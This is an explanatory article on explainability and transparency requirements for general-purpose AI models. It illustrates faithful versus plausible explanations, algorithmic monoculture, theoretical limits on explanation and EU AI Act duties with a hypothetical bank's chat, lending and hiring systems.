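# Explainability and Transparency Requirements for General-Purpose AI

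## What it means to explain an AI system

Explainability and transparency requirements for artificial intelligence are rules, mostly legal ones, that oblige organisations to disclose facts about the AI they build or use and to explain decisions it helps them make. They can apply to a bank that refuses a loan with the help of a model, an employer that uses one to sort job applications, and the company that trained the model. Lawmakers designed many of these rules for narrow AI systems, which are built and tested for one defined task, such as spotting fraudulent card payments. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a trained AI model that can do many tasks on instruction and that companies can build into many products. What anyone can truthfully explain about such a model depends on how it computes.

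### From inputs to outputs

To run a language model, software splits the input text into short pieces called tokens and converts each into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small units called neurons, loosely named after brain cells. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed adjustment to the sum and passes on the result. With inputs of 3 and 5 and weights of 0.2 and −0.4, the sum is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. A common adjustment turns negative sums into zero, in which case this neuron passes on zero. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to choose the next one. The model uses this same process to rate a loan application or reply to a customer.

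Developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). No programmer writes a rule such as "mark down short employment histories", so if the model behaves as though it had that rule, the rule exists only as the combined effect of a great many weights.

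This is why reading a network's weights does not give the reasons for its output. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one could print all of a network's weights together with its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. The printout would accurately show how the network produced its output, but for all but trivial problems nobody could understand it. The printout's length is only part of the problem. In an ordinary network each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), so we cannot expect any single number to stand for "income" or "risk". A weight also stays the same for every input, while its contribution changes with the numbers that reach it. The interpretability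 team at the AI company Anthropic writes of large language models, on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

Writers on AI use these words loosely, and some treat two of them as synonyms. It helps to distinguish them, because an organisation can provide one and still have to provide another.

Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as that it is in use, how its makers built and tested it, and what its limits are. A notice telling customers that a chatbot is answering them is one example. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, such as a letter telling an applicant that two missed payments led to the refusal, or of how the system behaves in general. Publishing all of a model's weights for anyone to download is very transparent in one respect,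 but it doesn't explain the model's outputs or behavior.

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question of how a model functions internally from the question of why it made a particular decision. The OpenAI researchers answered the first question for one small task, closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. They trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero, then cut a model down to the parts it needed for the task. These parts included two neurons and a handful of connections, which detect the opening mark and copy its type to the end. The remaining parts could do the task on their own, and the model failed without them. The researchers add that their models are much smaller than the leading ones, and that large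 parts of even these smaller models remain unexplained.

There is no agreed definition of an explanation. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four earlier attempts and defined an explanation, roughly, as information that helps a member of some target group understand something in a given context and for a given goal. Under this definition, the same text can be an explanation for an engineer but not for a loan applicant. The definition does not require the information to be true, however, so a clear but false story might count as an explanation. The three researchers go on to propose including correctness in the definition.

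### Telling explanations apart

An explanation can cover one decision or the whole system. The technical literature calls the first kind local, as in "We refused your application because repayments already take 45% of your income", and the second global, as in "Across all applications, existing debt affects the score more than anything else". A global explanation can be accurate and still be wrong about a particular applicant who was refused for a different reason.

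Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are understandable by design. For example, a lender might add points for a clean payment record, subtract points for debt and approve everyone above a threshold, so the points themselves explain each decision. A neural network needs a separate explanation produced after the fact, called a post-hoc explanation. Common methods score how much each input contributed to the output (feature attribution) or identify which change in the inputs would have changed the outcome (counterfactual explanation). With a language model, people can also read its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer.

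Ramachandram and colleagues advise builders to prefer models that are understandable by design wherever performance allows. That is sensible for a points table, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the others. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this. Five years later, Ramachandram and colleagues still recommend attention as a source of insight into language models.

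The most important distinction is between faithful explanations, which report what drove the model's output, and plausible ones, which convince their reader. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes two extremes, an exact account in enormous lists of numbers, which is faithful but not plausible, and a neat, plausible summary in plain English that has nothing to do with the model's calculations.

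Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, when it was her postcode that had lowered her rating. The explanation is plausible, so she may spend a year raising her income for nothing, and nobody will look into the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

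People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but instead highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect how the model decided. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

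Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. That standard is more usable for anyone applying a legal requirement, though someone still has to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

### Who asks, and what for

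An affected person, someone about whom a decision is made with the help of an AI system, needs an explanation in order to contest the decision or to get a better one next time. To contest it, she has to know which facts about her counted, so that she can correct any that are wrong. To get a better decision, she needs advice she can rely on. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000, so she plans to save for two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, and she has no way of knowing. The explanation therefore also needs to tell her under what conditions the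 advice holds.

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. To use the system properly, its staff have to know what the system is for, where it is unreliable and when to overrule it. Ramachandram and colleagues describe a loan officer who receives a recommendation with a list of risk factors and must follow, modify or override it. They also cite a finding by Han and colleagues that experts in a field tend to trust explanations that match what they already believed, whereas lay people respond more to faithfulness. This finding should worry anyone who relies on the loan officer as a safeguard.

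The provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market, is mainly concerned with finding faults. Sheh and Monteath mention an image recogniser that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Highlighting the part of the picture that misled it helps, but engineers also want to know what in the training data caused the mistake, since that may show where else the recogniser will go wrong.

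An authority checking compliance needs test results and records that it can verify over many decisions, and it needs the true reasons for them. One well-written letter to one applicant is of little use for that. Sheh and Monteath argue that a service robot that took a surprising route may give its user whatever explanation the user will most readily accept, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour, but that safety investigations and compliance checks require the actual cause. Giving the most acceptable explanation seems harmless for a robot in a corridor, but a bank has less freedom to do so, because a letter that satisfies a customer may later be evidence before a regulator.

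*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) lists managers, auditors and support staff as people who also have questions about an AI system. It says that if the system's structure does not support an answer to one of their questions, an explanation method will produce an approximation at best and something misleading at worst.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI tools. But only 28% of users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Users' needs also varied with the task. When they chose the three most useful features, 12% picked a statement of what the system should not be used for if the question was low-stakes, and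 44% did if it concerned their health. The researchers recruited through an online panel and personal contacts, so the percentages are rough. The survey also had no separate group for affected persons, such as refused loan applicants, who may never have used the system that rated them.

### The model and the system built on it

A duty to explain can apply to a model or to a system, which are easy to confuse. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of its online guide to the EU AI Act, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into many other products. A system is what people use. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

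In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found the existing definitions of both terms inconsistent. To separate the two, they propose that a model consists of its "trained parameters and their architecture", meaning the weights and how they are connected. A system adds at least an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs. The system also includes the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot (its system prompt) and any database of documents the chatbot consults.

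The boundary between a model and the application built on it matters because the cause of an output may lie in either. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had elicited the behaviour. An explanation based only on the model's weights would have left out those components.

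### A bank with one model and three jobs

A hypothetical bank pays a provider for access to a general-purpose model instead of training its own. The bank's software sends text to the model and receives text back through a programming interface, but the bank never sees the model's weights. The provider knows how it trained the model but did not write the bank's instructions.

The bank uses the model for three tasks. In customer service, it answers questions about accounts and fees using the bank's product documents. In lending, it reads applicants' own descriptions of their work and rates from 1 to 5 how steady their income looks; a small scoring model then combines this rating with a few other figures. In recruitment, it compares CVs with a job description and returns a ranked list, and a recruiter invites people from the top. These are three systems built on one model, with the same weights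 but different instructions and surrounding software. The bank is the deployer of all three, and it can also count as their provider because it built them for its own use under its own name.

A bank has a general-purpose model rate each applicant's description of their work, then enters the rating into a scoring model simple enough to check by hand. The scoring model gives 12 points for each grade of the rating and 20 points for two years without a missed payment, subtracts one point for each per cent of income that goes on debts, and approves the loan at 50 points. An applicant with a rating of 2, no missed payments in two years and debts that take 10% of her income gets 24 + 20 − 10 = 34 points, so the bank refuses her. With a rating of 4, she would have scored 58 and got the loan. The bank can show her every step of this calculation, but that doesn't explain why the general-purpose model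 rated her description 2.

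## Why a model that serves many tasks is harder to explain

The bank wrote a few lines of instructions asking a general-purpose model to rate how steady each applicant's income looks. The ratings arrived the same day, and nobody had to decide what a correct rating would be. To train a narrow system for the same task, the bank would have needed several thousand past applications, each labelled with how steady the income turned out to be. Before anyone could write the labels, the bank would have had to define "steady", for example as no month without pay in the following two years. It could then have counted the system's mistakes and checked whether the system made more of them about self-employed people than about employees.

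In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use policing to make a general argument about how narrow systems differ from general-purpose models. Policing was among the first fields to use AI for risk scores, crime mapping and face recognition, and official guidance there asks for AI that is accurate, unbiased, explainable and accountable. Relins and Birks argue that these demands were manageable for narrow systems because whoever builds one has to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors anyway. An organisation using a general-purpose model can skip that work, and for many tasks it would not know how to do it.

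### What an open task takes away

A face recognition system either names the right person or doesn't, but a summary of a witness statement is harder to judge because it can mislead by omission even when every sentence is true. The bank's chatbot can likewise mislead by quoting the correct overdraft fee but omitting the rule that would have waived it. Even automatic tests can miss serious problems. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed such tests was often still unfit for use.

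Without a fixed standard, test results don't carry over well from one use to the next. Two police forces that use face recognition are doing the same task, so each can learn something from a study of the other. But the bank can learn very little about how a model rates incomes from its good score for answering questions about fees. Relins and Birks conclude that each deployment needs its own evidence. That evidence can also go out of date, because the provider may retrain or adjust the model, and the bank's tests describe only the version it tested.

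Bias is also harder to measure. With a narrow system, an auditor can compare error rates between groups. A general-purpose model's bias may instead appear in its wording, for instance when it describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and someone has to read many reports to notice. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues, who found that models can pass direct tests for prejudice and still associate race with crime when researchers probe them indirectly.

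A narrow system usually has a short list of inputs, and engineers can change them one at a time and watch the output. A general-purpose model can take free text, such as an applicant's description of her work, which could contain almost anything. The model's size also makes its outputs harder to explain. Baxter and Germani (2026) note in *Foundational values for foundation models* that a general model for medical images contains far more than any one task needs. Many of its neurons are active on a given image without contributing meaningfully to the prediction, so anyone looking for the cause has more to rule out.

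Relins and Birks doubt that the people who use the output can make up for all this by checking it. An officer who receives a match probability from a narrow system adds what she knows about the case and decides. To find the errors in a finished analysis, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, and then the model has saved her no work. Checking is hardest where the model lets people work outside their expertise. A recruiter who normally hires cashiers but now needs a database engineer cannot tell whether the model's ranking of CVs is sound. She would have to rely on the reasons the model gives, which may not be what drove the ranking. The model's prose can also mislead her. Relins and Birks cite an experiment with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

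The dilemma is real but somewhat overstated, because checking a summary often takes less work than writing one. If a summary gives a page number for every statement, a reviewer can verify the statements in minutes and needs to read the whole file only to find omissions. But omissions are what Relins and Birks worry about, so their concern still applies when a summary is used to decide whether anyone looks further.

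People can also use a general-purpose model in ways nobody planned. Building a new narrow system takes data, money and specialists, which limits the number of systems enough for auditors to keep up, but a new use of a general-purpose model takes only one prompt. Someone in the bank's complaints team might start pasting letters into it to sort them by urgency, without telling anyone. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems to be just a clerical convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. An explanation prepared for the planned uses would cover neither case, and it becomes hard to say which part of the judgement was the model's and who is responsible for it.

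### One flaw in many places

A flaw in a general-purpose model can turn up wherever organisations use the model, while a flaw in a narrow system mostly stays within its task. Suppose the bank's model underrates people who describe their work in short, plain sentences. It may also mark down their CVs, and the same flaw may affect their applications to other lenders and employers that bought access to the model. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), this happens partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. The paper adds that models adapted to many tasks make standardised errors more likely.

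If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will refuse one creditworthy applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model in the same way, all three will refuse one in ten. Each lender sees only its own refusals and may be able to give a reason that looks acceptable on its own.

Buying models from different providers reduces shared errors less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared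 Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because some applicants were unsuitable and any competent firms would have turned them down. But it does show that the firms' decisions were far from independent, even with a choice of models.

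Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make the best case against the worry. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Even when the algorithms differ, someone can be rejected everywhere if each algorithm ranks them second to a different person. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. This argument works better for jobs than for loans, because a lender that approves everyone above a threshold has no fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that under fixed thresholds an applicant has better chances when the algorithms differ. They reply that this amounts to assuming more jobs, which is a fair answer about hiring, but lenders can make more loans.

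Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each firm's own. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate in turn. Whatever the other firm does, each does better by switching to the shared algorithm, but the two hires together can be worse because the second firm no longer brings an independent opinion. Hedden and Raghavan reply that one could combine many algorithms into a single shared one, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

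How uniform a model makes people's decisions also depends on which choices they leave to it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), programmers who use AI assistants become more alike in the choices they delegate, such as style and default settings, but stay diverse in the approaches they choose themselves. Recruiters who write out their own criteria are therefore less likely to select the same people than recruiters who ask a model for "the best candidates".

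When organisations share a model, a letter explaining one refusal will not show the applicant that the same flaw has led to her refusal elsewhere. The letter is also likely to miss another cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) refers to work showing that for many tasks, several equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person, so the lender may have refused her partly because of which model it happened to buy. However, anyone who finds the flaw in a shared model can get it fixed for every organisation at once.

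### Narrow tools first, and a pause

Relins and Birks argue that public bodies should prefer a narrow tool when it can do the job and the data and skills to build it exist, and should document why when a narrow tool can't do the job. They also argue that police forces should pause the operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have worked out how to evaluate them for particular police tasks and have results. In their view, an independent body should decide when the evidence is sufficient and be able to suspend an approval when the provider changes the model.

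They also count a system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it. Under this rule the bank's lending system is general-purpose, although its last step is a points table that anyone can check by hand. For explanation purposes, the rule seems right, because the table doesn't show how the model produced its rating.

The rule overgeneralizes about accuracy. The rating has only five possible values, so the bank could have experienced staff rate a thousand old applications and count how often the model agrees, both overall and for each group. Kim and colleagues did much the same when they rated 450 pairs of CVs and job descriptions by hand and compared their ratings with those of 20 models. Once someone fixes the task and limits the output, much of what Relins and Birks say about unmeasurable accuracy no longer applies. Baxter and Germani describe the choice between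 general and purpose-built models as a spectrum, because developers can adapt a general model to one task more or less heavily. An inspector would do better to ask how tightly the task and its outputs are restricted than what kind of model the system uses.

Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, and that often no narrow tool will be available because the data are missing, the task is too new or the cost is too high. Both points weaken the case for preferring narrow tools, but the first weakens it less than it may appear to. Researchers could show that commercial gender classifiers were less accurate for some groups than for others because the task had right answers to check the results against.

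The pause is harder to defend as it stands. If every deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions, a ban on operational use blocks some of the evidence needed to lift it. Trials could avoid this by running the model on live cases without showing its output to anyone who decides them. The case for a pause also lacks a comparison with how well officers do the same work unaided. A pause still seems reasonable for long analyses that can affect someone's liberty, where nobody can yet say what a good one looks like, but not for sorting lost-property reports into ten categories.

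### A limit on complete explanations

Better research might one day make general-purpose models easier to explain, but only up to a limit. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four things cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the model is good at it, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful.

Completely faithful has a strict meaning here. A computer must be able to work out from the explanation, using a fixed set of rules for reading it, how probable the model makes every possible output, to any precision. A model's full code and weights meet this standard. A letter with two reasons for a refusal comes nowhere near it. Written out, with logarithms to base 2 so that everything is in bits, the theorem is:

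E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

X is an input, Y is a correct output for it, and E means the average over all inputs and outputs that occur in the task.

- Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gives to the correct output. Suzuki and Wang define perplexity as 1 divided by this probability, so −log Q(Y|X) is the log perplexity. It measures how far the model was from expecting the right answer: at a probability of 1/8 it is 3 bits, and a better model has a lower value.
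- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation for that input, and L is the largest number of bits a character takes up, 7 for plain English text. The extra logarithm is small by comparison.
- C(Y|X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the correct output, meaning the length of the shortest computer program that produces it from the input. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million random digits have high complexity.
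- c is a constant that is the same for every model, input and output.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. If the explanation yields the probability of every output, a standard coding method can give each output a code whose length is roughly its log perplexity. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce the correct output, so they form a program for it. Their combined length must therefore be at least that of the shortest program that produces that output.

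Suppose the correct answer to a request has a complexity of 100,000 bits. Ignoring small terms, the explanation for a poor model with a log perplexity of 90,000 bits needs at least 10,000 bits, or about 1,400 characters. For a good model with a log perplexity of 1,000 bits, the explanation needs at least 99,000 bits, or about 14,000 characters, which is some 2,500 words for a single answer. A better model needs a longer explanation because a complete explanation has to include what the model has learned about the task.

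The weights are at the other extreme. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits, while a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits of English a year. Reading the weights would therefore take 14 years. The theorem does not determine where the shortest complete explanation of a real model lies between 2,500 words and 14 years of reading. The complexity on the right-hand side of the inequality cannot be computed in general. It may also be close to the log perplexity, for example when a question has many equally good answers and even an excellent model cannot predict which one will appear. In that case the inequality places almost no constraint on the explanation. Suzuki and Wang construct an example in which the gap between complexity and log perplexity can be arbitrarily large, but they do not measure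 the gap for ordinary language.

Under these definitions, the theorem limits explanations of long outputs, such as the chatbot's replies, but puts almost no limit on explanations of yes-or-no decisions on loans and jobs, where an affected person most needs one. A rating from 1 to 5 carries less than 3 bits of information, and the order of ten CVs less than 22. A program that simply prints either output is so short that the theorem puts no real limit on explaining it. A complete explanation of a loan decision may still be far too long to read, but showing this would require a different proof. Suzuki and Wang do note that one can count the model's internal numbers as part of its output, which makes the output long again.

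The theorem also does not rule out partial explanations. "The rating would have been 4 if you had written that your contract is permanent" is short, can be true, and is useful to the applicant, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for the application, and leave measuring how faithful such explanations are to later work. They also allow for complete explanations of a simpler substitute model, which would perform less well. They advise lawmakers to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, likewise expects that explanation may never catch up with the models, but considers this less of a problem than it seems, because models and explanations can be useful even when wrong.

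### Doing without the explanation

If a complete explanation is out of reach and a partial one may mislead, an organisation might try to avoid needing one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls for inherently interpretable models and warns that explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices. A strong argument for this is that a post-hoc explanation is wrong wherever it differs from the model, and if it never differed, the organisation could drop the model and use the explanation to make decisions.

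Rudin's argument still holds for figures such as debts and missed payments, and a bank would have no good reason to replace a points table with a language model to weigh them. The argument is less help with an applicant's own description of her work, because a points table can't process free text. The bank could still follow Rudin in part. It could ask the model for facts, such as the starting date and the type of contract, instead of a rating, show them to the applicant for correction, and award points for them by a published rule. The model would remain opaque, but the applicant could catch its mistakes. Some information in her text would be lost, and the bank can test whether that makes its decisions worse.

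Others deny that opacity is the real problem. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, disputes the claim that doctors can trust an accurate system only if it can also justify its recommendations, and argues that tested reliability can matter more. Doctors prescribed aspirin for over 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and it is still not fully clear how lithium steadies people's moods. Trials showed that these drugs helped, and patients would have been worse off if doctors had waited to learn how they worked. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, adds that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is a poor tool for solving the problems that led people to ask for it. Someone worried about discrimination, for instance, can test for it directly.

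This view is persuasive for drugs, because a drug stays the same from year to year and regulators approve it for named conditions after trials on patients who have them. It applies to a general-purpose model only to the extent that someone defines a single task, tests the model on the people concerned, and tests it again whenever the provider changes it. The bank can do this for its income ratings, but it can test its chatbot only on the questions it thinks of. Grote takes an intermediate position in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it may keep people from making sure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it, or from making good decisions with it. The first problem is more likely when a model serves many tasks. Even thorough testing of the ratings doesn't give a refused applicant a way to show that hers is wrong.

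Zerilli and colleagues object that people are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, and the reasons she gives may be ones she thought of afterwards. If the law accepts her reasons, it is not obvious why a model should have to meet a higher standard. This is a fair objection to demands for a complete account of a model's workings. The comparison is also more natural for a general-purpose model, which gives its reasons in fluent prose much as she does. But a shared model can repeat one quirk at every lender that uses it, whereas loan officers have different quirks that affect only their own applicants. It is also possible to ask more of a model because a bank can test it in ways that are impractical with a person, such as running the same application through it a thousand times with one word changed.

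## Working out which duties apply to each use

The bank's three systems run on the same model but are subject to different legal requirements. The EU AI Act mainly requires a notice for the customer chat, while the loan and hiring systems are on the act's list of high-risk uses, which have much heavier requirements. The European Commission cites an estimate from when it was drafting the act that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it.

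### Use, role, people and place

An organisation can find its duties by answering four questions about each use.

1. What happens to the output? "We use a language model" is too vague to classify. "The model rates how steady an applicant's income looks, and the rating goes into her credit score" is specific enough.
2. What is the organisation's role? The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties and the deployer has fewer. An organisation that builds a system for its own use can be both, as the bank is.
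3. Whom does the system affect? Some duties protect people who talk to a system, and others protect people it evaluates, who may never see it. Systems that assess only companies often fall outside the rules.
4. Where are the organisation and the people? The AI Act covers deployers in the EU, but also providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A bank in Toronto that scores loan applicants for its Dublin branch has to comply.

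The answers can change without anyone buying new software. If the complaints team starts using the chatbot to sort letters, that is a new use, and someone has to go through the questions again.

The organisation can use these answers to find the facts that trigger a duty. Laws use four main triggers. The AI Act relies mostly on the system's purpose. European data protection law has special rules for decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Other duties depend on the model's capability, which lawmakers usually estimate from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Some rules apply to a regulated sector such as banking, whatever technology a company uses.

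The compute trigger mostly concerns companies that make models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives the EU's indicative criteria for a general-purpose model as 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or audio. Stricter duties start at 10^25 operations, and California and New York also have laws for makers of the largest models. The bank has none of these duties because it only buys access to a model.

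Each trigger has a weakness. Compute is easy to measure, but it is the same whether the model explains an overdraft fee or rates an applicant. A rule for the banking sector covers the bank's CV ranking but not the same ranking at a supermarket. The kind of decision matters most to the person affected, but applying that test requires finding out how much of the decision staff actually make. Purpose works well for a narrow system, which has only one, but for a general-purpose model the law must first specify whose purpose counts.

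### The customer chat

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must be told no later than the first interaction. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes chatbot disclosure as a duty of deployers. The act places it on the provider, but this makes no difference for the bank, which is both provider and deployer because it built the chat itself.

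The provider also has to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. According to Mayer Brown, the European Commission's final transparency guidelines, adopted on 20 July 2026, allow an exception for content that people consume immediately, but only if marking is technically infeasible and those people know that the content comes from an AI. A bank might try to rely on this exception for chat replies, but customers can save and forward them, so marking them would be safer.

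The guidelines require more of AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the bank had an agent write to an applicant's employer to confirm her contract, the agent would have to tell the employer's staff both facts. Where contact with people is reasonably likely but not certain, the provider must make disclosure the default.

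A notice at the top of the chatbot window satisfies the disclosure duty even if the chatbot gives a wrong answer. The notice doesn't explain to the customer why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

The bank also has to watch what the chat can do. According to the law firm William Fry, a system with a broad purpose counts as high-risk if it includes even one high-risk function. A chat that explains how to apply for a loan is still a customer service tool. If it can also look at a customer's account and tell her whether she would qualify, it is assessing her creditworthiness, and the bank would have to meet the high-risk requirements for the entire chat.

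### The loan and hiring systems

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Or it can serve a use listed in Annex III of the act, which covers eight areas, including employment and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

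The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. It must also make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. For the loan system, staff would need to know what a rating of 2 means and when not to trust it. A general statement that the model "assesses income" would probably not be enough.

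The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat linked components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. The rating clearly has that influence, because the difference between the lowest and highest rating is worth 48 points and an applicant needs 50 for approval. Under the draft, the bank therefore couldn't keep its loan system off the list just because the points table, not the general-purpose model, approves or refuses the loan.

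A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by telling a loan officer to confirm each result. In the draft, the European Commission explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and that the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

There is an exemption in Article 6(3) for listed uses that pose little risk. DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), sets out its four alternative conditions:

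- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment that a person then makes.

Whichever condition applies, the system must not materially influence the outcome. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to judge their finances or performance at work. The income rating does this, so the bank would lose the exemption on this ground alone.

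Refusals would be easier to explain if the bank had the model extract facts, such as the type of contract, instead of rating applicants. The legal class probably wouldn't change, because the extracted facts still feed a credit decision. The European Commission would exempt a preparatory function only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the case. This seems right for protecting applicants, since a wrongly extracted contract type can still lead the bank to refuse someone a loan. But the bank would then get no lighter treatment under the act for choosing the more explainable design.

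The details of the loan also matter. According to DLA Piper, the draft counts mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. Fraud detection is exempt only if it is the system's main purpose, and the exemption does not cover checks for money laundering. Systems that assess only companies are outside the listed use, even when the bank looks at the owner's creditworthiness to back a company loan. A system that rates a self-employed designer's own finances for a personal loan is within the listed use, because she is still a natural person.

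In hiring, the draft distinguishes between handling applications and judging applicants. DLA Piper lists structuring CV data, finding duplicates and planning interviews as tasks that can avoid the high-risk class. Filtering, scoring and ranking candidates will usually be high-risk. The bank's recruiter invites people from the top of a ranked list, so the system that produces the list is high-risk even though she makes the final choice.

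In some cases, a small difference in the instructions determines whether a use is high-risk. Mayer Brown gives the example of a tool that writes job descriptions. The tool may be exempt if a person has already decided which qualifications the job needs, but it is high-risk if it generates the qualifications itself. With a general-purpose model, a recruiter could move from the first use to the second by leaving two lines out of her prompt. The bank would therefore have to control how staff use the tool as well as record what it bought.

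A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes into use, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request. Lawmakers shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register.

| Use | Why the AI Act applies | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | People interact with it directly | Tell them it is an AI, and mark generated content | 2 August 2026, with a later date for marking by older systems |
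| Income rating for loans | It helps assess a person's creditworthiness | Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
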